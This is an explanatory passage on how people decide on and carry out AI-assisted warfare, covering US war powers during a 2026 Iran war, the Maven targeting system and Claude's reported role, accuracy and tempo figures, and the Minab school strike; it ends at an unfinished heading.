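# Human decision-making and command in AI-assisted warfare

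## Who decides on a war, and who carries the decision out?

In AI-assisted warfare, people use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, find and rank targets, plan operations or draft advice. Most of the software consists of AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and offer assessments, targets or options that a person may accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses a similar definition and lists tasks these systems can already help with, including telling friendly from enemy units, proposing courses of action, allocating supplies and deciding which casualties to treat first. It adds that most military versions are still in development, though armed forces have begun to use some. Other writers also apply the term "decision-support system" to tools that only combine and display data. Large language models, such as Claude or GPT,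 are a newer addition. They are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and draft documents.

How much such advice matters depends on who receives it and what that person can decide. A government decides whether to begin or join a war, which scholars call the resort to force. Once fighting starts, far more people decide how to conduct it, including what to strike, with which weapon, and at what risk to civilians. Different bodies of law govern these two kinds of decision. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, while the law of armed conflict binds every side once war has begun, whoever started it. A state acting in lawful self-defence can therefore still commit war crimes, and a pilot is not a war criminal just for flying in an illegal war.

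### The American chain of command

In the United States, an order to fight starts with the president, who is commander-in-chief under the Constitution and the only person who can order the use of nuclear weapons. The order passes to the secretary of defense and then to a combatant commander, the senior officer responsible for US forces in one region or for one function, such as transport. Federal statute sets this chain of command. In 2026 the combatant commander whose region included Iran was Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which covers the Middle East.

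The commander's planning staff turns the president's aims into a campaign, setting out how many aircraft to use, from which bases and in what order. A targeting cell of intelligence analysts and operations officers finds specific places and people to strike, checks them and submits them for approval. Military lawyers, or judge advocates, advise on whether an attack would be lawful, but the commander decides. An operator, such as a pilot or missile crew, fires the weapon, but must refuse a plainly unlawful order. A president or commander may keep the power to approve strikes on the most sensitive targets and let subordinates approve the rest.

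The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is outside this chain. He advises the president and may pass orders along, but by law he commands no forces. The National Security Council, a committee of cabinet members with a staff in the White House, also advises the president, but its members cannot bind him by a vote. Intelligence agencies estimate what an enemy has and what it will do. Allies decide for their own forces and may control bases, airspace or information that an American campaign needs. Congress has the power to declare war and to fund it, which on paper makes it the strongest check on the president.

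### Congress and the 60-day limit

The main statute on that check is the War Powers Resolution, which Congress enacted over President Nixon's veto on 7 November 1973. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress was concerned after Vietnam about presidents sending forces to fight without its authorisation. Anderson (2026) explains the statute's time limits in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where circumstances clearly point to imminent hostilities. Unless Congress has authorised the operation, he must end it within 60 days of the report or its due date, whichever is earlier. A president who uses the whole reporting window therefore has 62 days. He can add up to 30 more by certifying that he needs the time to withdraw the troops safely. As ABC News (2026)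 points out, the 60 days give him no new authority to fight.

Congress also gave itself a way to stop a war sooner. Under the U.S. Code, the president must remove forces from unauthorised hostilities at any time if both chambers so direct by concurrent resolution, which does not require his signature. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such a measure has no legal effect unless it goes to the president. That leaves the joint resolution, which he can veto. If he does, Congress must vote a second time, by a two-thirds majority, to end hostilities it never approved (Defense One, 2026).

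Presidents of both parties have also read the 60-day limit narrowly. Anderson's examples include Reagan in Lebanon, Clinton in Kosovo, Obama in Libya and Biden in Yemen. The Obama administration argued that limited air operations with little risk to Americans were not "hostilities". Others have argued that a pause in the fighting ends the hostilities, so the next exchange of fire starts a new 60-day period. Courts have so far dismissed the lawsuits without ruling on the substance. Anderson thinks service members would have a better chance in court than individual legislators, because they can show a personal injury. Anderson also thinks a 2012 Supreme Court decision has weakened one of the usual grounds for dismissal.

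### Germany and the United Kingdom

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the German government must get the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before sending armed forces into an armed operation abroad. A 2005 statute sets out the procedure. The government submits a motion that gives the mission, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, duration and cost. Members can accept or reject the motion but cannot amend it, and they can later recall the troops. When danger is imminent, the government may act first and seek consent afterwards.

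In the United Kingdom the power to go to war belongs formally to the Crown, and the prime minister and cabinet exercise it. No statute requires them to ask Parliament. Tony Blair held a vote before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and a later government accepted a convention that the House of Commons should have a chance to debate beforehand, except in an emergency. In 2013 the Commons rejected action in Syria by 285 votes to 272, and David Cameron dropped the plan. Theresa May joined strikes on Syria in 2018 without a vote, and Rishi Sunak did the same in Yemen in 2024.

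The three systems differ most in what happens if the legislature does nothing. German troops stay at home, British troops still go, and in the United States the statute requires troops to be withdrawn after 60 days. The war with Iran tested that requirement.

### The decision to attack Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Two New York Times reconstructions, both based largely on anonymous interviews, describe how President Trump came to order the attack. *All the President’s men*, by Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, appeared in the first days of the war. *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), which The Irish Times published in April, draws on reporting for a book.

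Israel, a US ally, did much of the early pushing for strikes on Iran. In December 2025 its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked Trump to approve Israeli strikes on Iran's missile sites. In mid-January Trump was threatening strikes of his own, but the United States had no aircraft carrier in the region, and Netanyahu asked him to wait until Israel's defences were ready. According to Mazzetti and colleagues, the Pentagon needed until mid-February to assemble a force that could fight for several weeks. Meanwhile, American envoys were negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme.

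On 11 February Netanyahu argued in the White House Situation Room that bombing could destroy Iran's missile programme within weeks, that Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, and that an uprising might bring down the government. American analysts worked overnight on these claims. They concluded that US forces could kill the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, but that the scenarios of an uprising and a new secular government were detached from reality. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, told Trump the next day that the scenarios for regime change were "farcical". Trump replied that regime change would be "their problem". According to the Irish Times, his decision did not depend on regime change.

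On 18 February, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, presented options ranging from a limited strike, meant to pressure Iran in the negotiations, to a campaign to topple its government. He warned of American casualties and a heavy drain on munitions, and on other occasions warned that the strait would be difficult to keep open. He took no position on whether to attack, because he saw his job as setting out options and risks. One person familiar with his exchanges with Trump thought the president confused tactical advice with strategic counsel. Caine might describe a serious difficulty and then remark that the United States had a nearly unlimited supply of cheap precision bombs, and Trump seemed to think the second remark cancelled the first.

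The two accounts of Vice-President JD Vance's role are hard to reconcile. Mazzetti and colleagues report that on 18 February he argued that a limited strike would be a mistake and that the United States, if it attacked, should "go big and go fast". They say Trump had been leaning towards a small strike first and that the argument seemed to resonate with him. In the later account, Vance was the war's strongest opponent, who preferred no strikes, tried to steer Trump towards limited action, and argued for overwhelming force only once a large campaign seemed certain. Both accounts could be true, depending on whether Trump had already made up his mind by 18 February, as several advisers later said he had. If he had not, Vance may have helped to enlarge the war despite opposing it.

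At the final meeting, on 26 February, Vance called the war a bad idea but said he would support it. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense and the war's strongest advocate in the cabinet, argued that they would have to deal with Iran eventually. The White House counsel advised that the plan was legal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio thought that destroying the missile programme was an achievable goal but that regime change was a bad one. Caine offered no opinion. The White House had excluded the treasury secretary, the energy secretary and the director of national intelligence to prevent leaks, although under federal law the two secretaries are members of the National Security Council and the director is its intelligence adviser.

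The two governments settled the date and gave up a plan to strike at night because the CIA had learned that Khamenei and other leaders would be at his compound in Tehran on the Saturday morning. The Washington Examiner's *How the Iran conflict was launched*, which relays Caine's description, puts Trump's order at 3:38 p.m. on Friday 27 February, 22 minutes before the deadline Caine had given him. The order read: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." Aircrews then made their last checks and rehearsals.

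Neither reconstruction mentions an AI system in any of these meetings. The analysts who worked through the night of 11 February may have used one, but nobody has reported it. The evidence that AI was used in this war concerns how it was fought. Klare (2026) cites senior officials in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* as saying that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, its main AI-enabled targeting platform, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

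### What Congress did

Trump did not ask Congress for authorisation. On 24 February Rubio and Ratcliffe briefed the Gang of Eight (the party leaders of both chambers and the heads of the intelligence committees). The briefing covered the intelligence and the possible timing, but according to Mazzetti and colleagues, Rubio did not mention that the administration was considering regime change.

Trump's report reached Congress on 2 March, within the 48-hour deadline. The Senate then rejected a resolution to stop the war, and on 5 March the House voted 219 to 212 to block a non-binding one, both largely on party lines, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War* (2026). The 60-day limit ran out on 1 May. That day Trump wrote to congressional leaders that there had been no exchange of fire since a ceasefire on 7 April and that the hostilities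 had therefore "terminated".

Anderson finds this hard to reconcile with the statute, which also covers imminent hostilities. US forces had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and on 19 April they had fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine. Earlier administrations that relied on pauses in the fighting filed a new report after each incident, but Trump's had not, at least publicly. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) goes further and argues that the war violated the Constitution and the UN Charter as well as the deadline.

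On 23 June the Senate voted 50 to 48 for a concurrent resolution that the House had already passed. Khaleej Times' *US Senate passes war powers resolution to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* (2026) reports that this was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces from hostilities. The White House held that the act was unconstitutional and did not bind the president, and Trump ignored the vote. In mid-July, when US and Iranian forces were again exchanging fire, he met Vance, Rubio, Hegseth, Caine and Ratcliffe in the Situation Room to discuss massive new strikes, according to Axios' *Trump held Situation Room meeting on massive new Iran strikes* (2026). Most of them had advised him in February.

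The House passed further resolutions in July and September, the latter by 220 to 204, as Arab News' *US House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026) reports. In the Senate, the vote on 24 September failed by 49 to 50, and on 19 November, after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections, senators rejected another House resolution by 48 to 51. Thom Tillis, a Republican who voted yes in September and no in November, told CBS News that the measure was "just a statement from Congress" (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

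Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 but will lack the votes to break a Senate filibuster or override a veto. Anderson (2026) concludes in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that they must wait for bills that Trump would find hard to veto. Government funding bills are the obvious candidates. In early December, four Democratic senators proposed barring the Pentagon from spending appropriated money on operations against Iran, including the blockade, without authorisation. The exceptions include defence against an Iranian attack and the evacuation of Americans (Common Dreams, *Warren Says 'Not One More Penny' for Trump's Illegal Iran War*). The two parties had not agreed on any restriction by 3 December, eight days before existing funding was due to expire.

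The War Powers Resolution made Trump report on time and offer a legal argument on the sixtieth day, but it did not stop the war.

### Three models of a government's decision

Was this one man's choice, or the product of plans, schedules and arguments among officials? The political scientist Graham Allison asked the same kind of question about the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, in a 1969 article and then in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). He set out three models of how governments act, each meant to show different causes of the same event. Allison was not writing about AI, so the predictions below extend his reasoning.

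The rational actor model treats a government as a single person who weighs costs and benefits and picks the best option. It explains well why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. Moscow had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil but plenty of shorter-range ones, so placing some of those in Cuba, near Florida, was a cheap way to narrow the gap. On this model, AI matters because it affects the information leaders have. They should choose better with more accurate estimates of the enemy's strength and likely response, and worse with false ones. The Iran case suggests a limit to this. The analysts rebutted half of Netanyahu's pitch within a day, and Trump appears to have accepted their findings but still went to war for the other half.

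Allison's organisational process model starts from the fact that governments act through large organisations, which do what they have practised. Soviet leaders wanted to keep the missiles in Cuba secret until they were ready, but the crews laid out the sites in the pattern they used at home and did not camouflage them. American analysts recognised the sites in photographs from a U-2 spy plane. In this model, AI would change organisations' routines, affecting how quickly a staff can produce a plan, which options it has ready, and how far a database error spreads before anyone notices. The president might choose from options shaped by an AI product without ever seeing that product. Routine mattered in 2026 too, since the time needed to move ships and interceptors determined when a long campaign became possible.

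In the governmental politics model, a decision results from bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and access to the leader. When President Kennedy first met his advisers about the missiles in Cuba, most of them leaned towards an air strike. Over the following days Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, pressed for a naval blockade, and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. A coalition formed around the blockade while the Joint Chiefs went on arguing for a strike. On this view, AI gives an advantage to whoever controls the system, sees its output first or can quote it in the meeting. It may also give every faction output that supports its position. Before the Iran war, the CIA drew up several scenarios for what might follow Khamenei's death, without much confidence in any, and a number of senior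 officials seized on the one in which pragmatic officers of the Revolutionary Guard took over. Software that generates dozens of scenarios would make it easier for officials to pick the one they prefer.

Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that the bargaining model understates presidents' responsibility, since they choose the participants and can overrule them. Events in February 2026 largely support his argument. The group was deliberately small, and everyone in it eventually deferred to Trump. If that is typical, AI will affect decisions to use force mainly through what one leader is willing to hear, and the conduct of war through the organisations under that leader.

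### In, on and out of the loop

Those organisations also decide how much a machine may do by itself. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some ship defences against incoming missiles work this way, because a missile may arrive before anyone could approve each shot. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks its target and nobody can intervene. The usual example is a loitering munition that searches an area for radar signals and dives on the source.

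A decision-support system that only recommends keeps a human in the loop by definition, because a person can reject its recommendations. But that person may lack the time, knowledge or inclination to do so. Human involvement can also vary between steps of a single strike. Software may label thousands of images that nobody checks one by one, and an officer may then approve a target identified from those labels.

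The table below follows the decision from the White House down to the weapon. Klare's article supports the entries in the last column for the combatant commander, the planning staff and the targeting cell. The other entries in that column are inferences from what such software can do.

| Participant | Decision | AI product that may now reach them |
|---|---|---|
| President | Whether to go to war, for what aims, and when to stop | A briefing that analysts prepared with the help of a language model |
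| National Security Council | Which options and objections to put to the president | Draft option papers and summaries of agency reports |
| Intelligence agencies | What to report about the enemy's strength and intentions | Machine-sorted images and intercepts; generated scenarios |
| Congress | Whether to authorise, fund or end the war | Official briefings that rest on AI-assisted analysis |
| Allies | Whether to join, lend bases or share intelligence | Shared target data or a shared map of the battlefield |
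| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | What military advice to give | Forecasts of casualties and munitions use |
| Secretary of defense | Which forces to send, and what orders to pass on | Comparisons of force packages and their readiness |
| Combatant commander | How to run the campaign and which strikes to approve | A single picture of the battlefield and ranked target lists |
| Planning staff | Which units and weapons to use, and in what order | Generated courses of action that match units to targets |
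| Targeting cell | Which places and people to nominate for attack | Candidate targets, and new lists after each damage assessment |
| Military lawyer | Whether to advise that an attack is lawful | A target file with an automated estimate of civilian harm |
| Operator | Whether to fire, hold or abort | Coordinates and a recommended weapon or approach |

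## What do AI systems do between intelligence and a strike?

The US military uses the joint targeting cycle to take a target from a first report to a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the edition in force before a 2026 revision, divides the cycle into six phases, and staffs can work on several at once. Deliberate targeting is for targets that planners know about beforehand and can schedule, while dynamic targeting is a faster process for those that turn up during the fighting, usually within the current 24 hours, such as a missile launcher that has just left its shelter.

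The Maven Smart System is now used in most of this cycle. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 so that software could search drone video for people and vehicles. Google worked on the project at first but left after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. Every US combatant command now uses the platform, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and staffs have also begun to run supply and budget data through it. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on official demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents, so it is better evidence of what the software can do than of how well it works in a war.

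### Choosing the targets

In phase 1, the joint force commander sets objectives and guidance: what the strikes should achieve, which kinds of target come first, how firmly analysts must identify a target before an attack, and who may approve what. Staff officers draft this guidance and the commander approves it. Maven can supply a map of friendly and enemy positions and draft courses of action to compare. Nobody has reported that it set any of the Iran campaign's aims.

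Phase 2, target development, takes the most analysis. Analysts pick an enemy system such as air defence, break it down into airfields, radar sites and missile batteries, and work out which parts matter most and how fast the enemy could repair them. Each candidate target gets an electronic folder for intelligence, aimpoints and legal information. The commander can, but need not, ask the intelligence agencies to vet a target that may have a civilian use, and their answer is not binding. A board or similar body must then validate the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Hospitals, schools and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list. Subordinate commanders nominate the validated targets they want to attack in a given period, often more than the available forces can reach, and the joint force commander approves a ranked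 list.

Maven's first role in this phase is data fusion, which combines information from many sensors into one picture. Radar, drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals arrive in different formats, and analysts used to consult them on separate systems, sometimes carrying printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and the number has since grown. Maven places them on a single map, so that a radar signal and a satellite image of the same spot appear together. Fusion does not update old records, however, and outdated intelligence reportedly led to the strike on a school in Minab on the war's first day.

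The second function is object detection. A computer-vision model learns from labelled images what a truck or a tank looks like from above. When it finds something similar in a new image, Maven draws a yellow box around it, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. Object detection is attractive because satellites collect far more images than analysts can review. An executive of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

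A user nominates a labelled object as a target by selecting the detection and moving it into a digital workflow, where the chain of command can consider it. According to Klare, commanders can also have the system draw up lists by category, such as radar stations or senior officers, and rank them by importance. People still approve the label, the validation and the final list, although approving a label can take very little time. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

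### Matching weapons and striking

Phase 3 is capabilities analysis. Specialists estimate which weapon would have the desired effect, how many it would take and at what angle they should arrive. Trained and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property. Maven automates part of the matching of weapons to targets. It ranks the aircraft and other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. If a missile launcher will probably move within 20 minutes, an aircraft half an hour away will probably arrive too late, even if it carries the ideal bomb, and one ten minutes away may not have enough fuel to get home. Software can rule out the first, flag the second and rank the rest in seconds.

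The Decoder, relaying a Guardian report, adds that the system considers stockpiles and how a weapon has performed against similar targets, and that it uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. How much weight lawyers gave that evaluation in Iran is unknown. Under the 2018 doctrine, a commander may not rely on a numerical process alone to decide on a strike that could harm civilians. If the expected harm exceeds a set level, the decision goes to the secretary of defense or the president.

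In phase 4 the commander decides and the staff assigns forces. Planners check which aircraft and munitions are ready, build an attack plan and issue tasking orders. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that people used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems to reach this point. Maven keeps the target, the proposed unit and the request for approval in one system. The commander still chooses which targets to attack and accepts or rejects the proposed pairing of unit and target.

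Phase 5 covers mission planning and the attack. Crews plan the route, timing and fuze settings. To strike a dynamic target, a staff has to find it, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and engage, while the target may be moving. Finding and fixing come before anyone authorises the strike, and AI speeds up both, according to GZERO Media (2026). A person with the authority to order the strike does so, and the staff can then watch the result on the same screen.

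In phase 6, combat assessment, analysts use images and reports to judge whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it. Maven stores their assessments. Klare reports that since Claude was added in late 2024, Maven can also review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. The staff can therefore return to phase 2 much sooner than before, and a mistaken damage report can shape the next list before anyone corrects it. A commander still decides whether to strike again.

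### What Claude did in the Iran war

Maven's computer-vision models search images. Its language model works mainly with text, including intelligence reports and records of what the vision models have detected. An analyst can ask it questions in ordinary English, get summaries, or have it look for patterns across thousands of detections over time. Palantir connects the model to Maven through a separate layer of software, so one company's model can in principle replace another's. During the Iran campaign the model was Anthropic's Claude, even though the Pentagon was already cutting ties with the company when the war began. The Pentagon has since signed agreements with Anthropic's competitors.

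In some accounts, Claude had a direct part in choosing targets. The Washington Post, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026), cited two people for its report that Maven "powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance while the military was planning for a possible strike. Lyngaas's CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites multiple sources familiar with US operations who said that tools like Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used Claude to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It cites the Post, but the passage Reece quotes concerns hundreds of suggestions before the war. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*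 (2026) relays the Post's figure of 1,000 as the number of targets the military struck.

Other accounts describe AI as a research assistant. A source directly familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that it mainly went through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarised them and picked out relevant information, while people still directed the targeting. Manson, who covers the subject for Bloomberg, gives a similar account in the interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). She says that language models were speeding up the processes that lead to a decision, not finding targets through computer vision.

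These accounts may disagree less than they seem to, because "generating a target" can mean different things. If Claude read hundreds of existing files and returned a ranked list with coordinates, one official could say it suggested hundreds of targets and another could say it summarised intelligence. Pete Hegseth's statement to senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions" is consistent with both accounts, since a person who approves a machine's list has still made the decision. But a ranked list affects what commanders look at first, so it matters more than a summary.

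Figures on use show only that people relied on the language model heavily. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* cites a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, a figure it extrapolated from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. If that is right, peak use was about 250,000 tokens per user per day, close to Breaking Defense's figure for a heavy civilian user. The spokesperson said that Maven can summarise intelligence reports and draft courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran.

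### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, by Emelia Probasco (2024) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco concluded that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. She studied how the corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. She and her team watched one of the exercises and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024.

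That is a hundredfold reduction in staff, if the two cells did the same work. But the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and Probasco deliberately left out operational details, so outsiders cannot check how she measured performance. The staff count also excludes the developers who kept the algorithms working and the analysts elsewhere who supplied intelligence. Tech Brew later wrote that AI "apparently" cut the team to about 20 people in Iran too, but Probasco's study was published eighteen months before that war, so it cannot support this claim.

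Army leaders hoped that units using Maven would make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### How accurate is it?

Reports of Project Maven's first months conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites about 80% accuracy in identifying people, vehicles and types of building one week after combat trials began in late 2017. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong, and that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it could help. During one raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human observer had missed.

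In the only published comparison with human analysts, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so about 84% of the time. The training images came largely from deserts, and accuracy fell in other surroundings. The corps had encountered this problem in 2022, when it began helping Ukraine and found that the algorithms performed poorly with snow and tanks. Developers collected new satellite images and retrained the models, sometimes overnight.

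A single percentage does not show which kind of error a model makes, which is what a commander would most want to know. A model that misses 40 of every 100 tanks lets some enemy vehicles escape, while one that mislabels 40 of every 100 objects may present a civilian truck to an officer as a target. An analyst reviewing the yellow boxes can catch a false label, but someone must also search the rest of the image to find a missed tank.

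CSIS says Maven has by all accounts improved dramatically since then, but gives no new accuracy figure. Stanley has said his office tests its algorithms diligently. Without published results, nobody outside the military can tell whether the software that marked targets in Iran was better or worse than an analyst.

### One target every 86 seconds

On the first day of the war, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran. One thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If twenty teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target.

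This arithmetic is only illustrative, since it assumes a number of teams and treats each target as if someone found, reviewed and struck it on the same day. Combatant commands keep databases of targets for wars they may have to fight, and the suggestions the Post described came during planning. If staff had spread 1,000 reviews evenly over the six weeks before the war, they would have faced about 24 a day, and a single team working twelve hours a day could have spent half an hour on each. But a file approved in January may be wrong by the end of February. The time pressure would have been greatest for targets that appeared on the day, which would have arrived about every 14 minutes if they made up a tenth of the total.

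The Pentagon has not published the split between prepared and dynamic targets. General Michael Kurilla, Admiral Cooper's predecessor at Central Command, said at Vanderbilt University that the command had built a system to "dynamically prosecute" over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and that Cooper was using it against Iran. If he meant "dynamically" in the doctrinal sense, more of the review may have happened under pressure than the planning suggests.

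The pace fell after the first day. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Manson recalled a total of about 6,000 after ten days, which would mean about 600 a day until then and 250 a day afterwards. A prepared list that was running out could explain the decline, as could a shortage of munitions or of targets worth hitting.

It is harder to say how much of the speed came from AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures can't both be right if they measure the same thing. GZERO Media reports that Manson also says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. At 5,000 a day, twenty teams would have under six minutes for each target. But processing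 a target doesn't mean striking it, and the campaign's published totals are far below that rate. Manson worries that the work behind a commander's decision now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to check it.

### Lavender, Gospel and Delta

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raised that worry earlier. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and its Lavender system searches databases for people who may belong to armed groups. Tech Brew reported that, according to a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces, one Israeli system could generate about 100 targets per day, compared with about 50 per year previously.

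In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced, mostly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that people had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin and argue that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. They make this argument in a footnote and do not examine the evidence in detail.

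Even if they are right about the review time, the commanders' threshold still matters. If software scores people by how likely they are to be fighters, a commander who lowers the required score gets more names, and a larger share of them will be wrong. A careful reviewer can remove some of those errors if the file contains other evidence. If the reviewer sees only the information that produced the score, more time will help much less. Both explanations can be true, since an army can accept a low threshold and also review names quickly.

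Ukraine's Delta is closer to the part of Maven that combines data. It puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared digital map so units can see where the enemy is. Kahn and colleagues list it with two other Ukrainian systems, GisArta and Kropyva, as tools that combine and search battlefield data and provide algorithmic recommendations. They do not say that Delta produces lists of people to kill, and it has drawn much less controversy than Lavender.

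Maven also contributed directly to Ukraine's targeting. From the spring of 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps passed the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest", each with an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. The Americans avoided the word "target" to avoid implying that they had joined the war. They sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to Kraus. The Ukrainians decided whether to fire, but Manson told Bateman that sometimes only seconds passed between an American finding something and a Ukrainian acting on it.

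## How did a school in Minab become an approved target?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Outsiders know more about this strike than about any other American targeting error, but the US government has not formally accepted responsibility or published the Pentagon's inquiry. Most of the evidence about the cause therefore comes from satellite images and from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

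### From naval base to school

The building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes the school as one of more than 30 with the same name, which serve families close to the Guard and other state institutions. Some pupils had a parent on the base, and others just lived nearby.

Satellite images show roughly when the building changed use. In 2013 it shared a compound with the base, but by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation from September, says that builders had apparently finished the walls by 2017 and that a commercially available image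 from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

None of this changed the target database. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had labelled the building a legitimate military target because it had once been part of the base. A former senior defense official, cited in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that specialised analysts designate targets years in advance, with layers of oversight, but that an entry may then go unreviewed until a commander considers a strike. A correct label could therefore become wrong within a few years without anyone breaking a rule.

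In 2019 an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. A US official told Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school and that the discovery did not spread far enough among the military staffs and intelligence agencies. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The analyst's supervisors, or whoever maintained the entry, could have removed the target at this point by correcting one record. The missing link does not explain why nobody transferred the information by hand.

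Someone had to copy the 2019 note into the target database, MIDB, because the system dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The DIA oversees both MIDB and its planned replacement, an automated system called MARS, which is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The Decoder adds that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and that in the mid-2010s American target data for Syria were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. The DIA was best placed to fix these problems and had plenty of warning. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of the agency's analysts. Even a finished MARS might not have saved the school, because it would have needed access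 to the 2019 note or a way to compare old images with new ones.

The no-strike list was a separate safeguard, and a school belongs on it whatever the target database contains. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress ordered in 2022, was working to update these lists until Hegseth cut its staff. Wes Bryant, who led the office's assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped this work and that people in the Pentagon knew the list was out of date. Nobody can say whether the office would have reached Minab in time, but its staff would have been looking for schools, unlike the target analysts, who were looking for naval bases.

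### Approving the target

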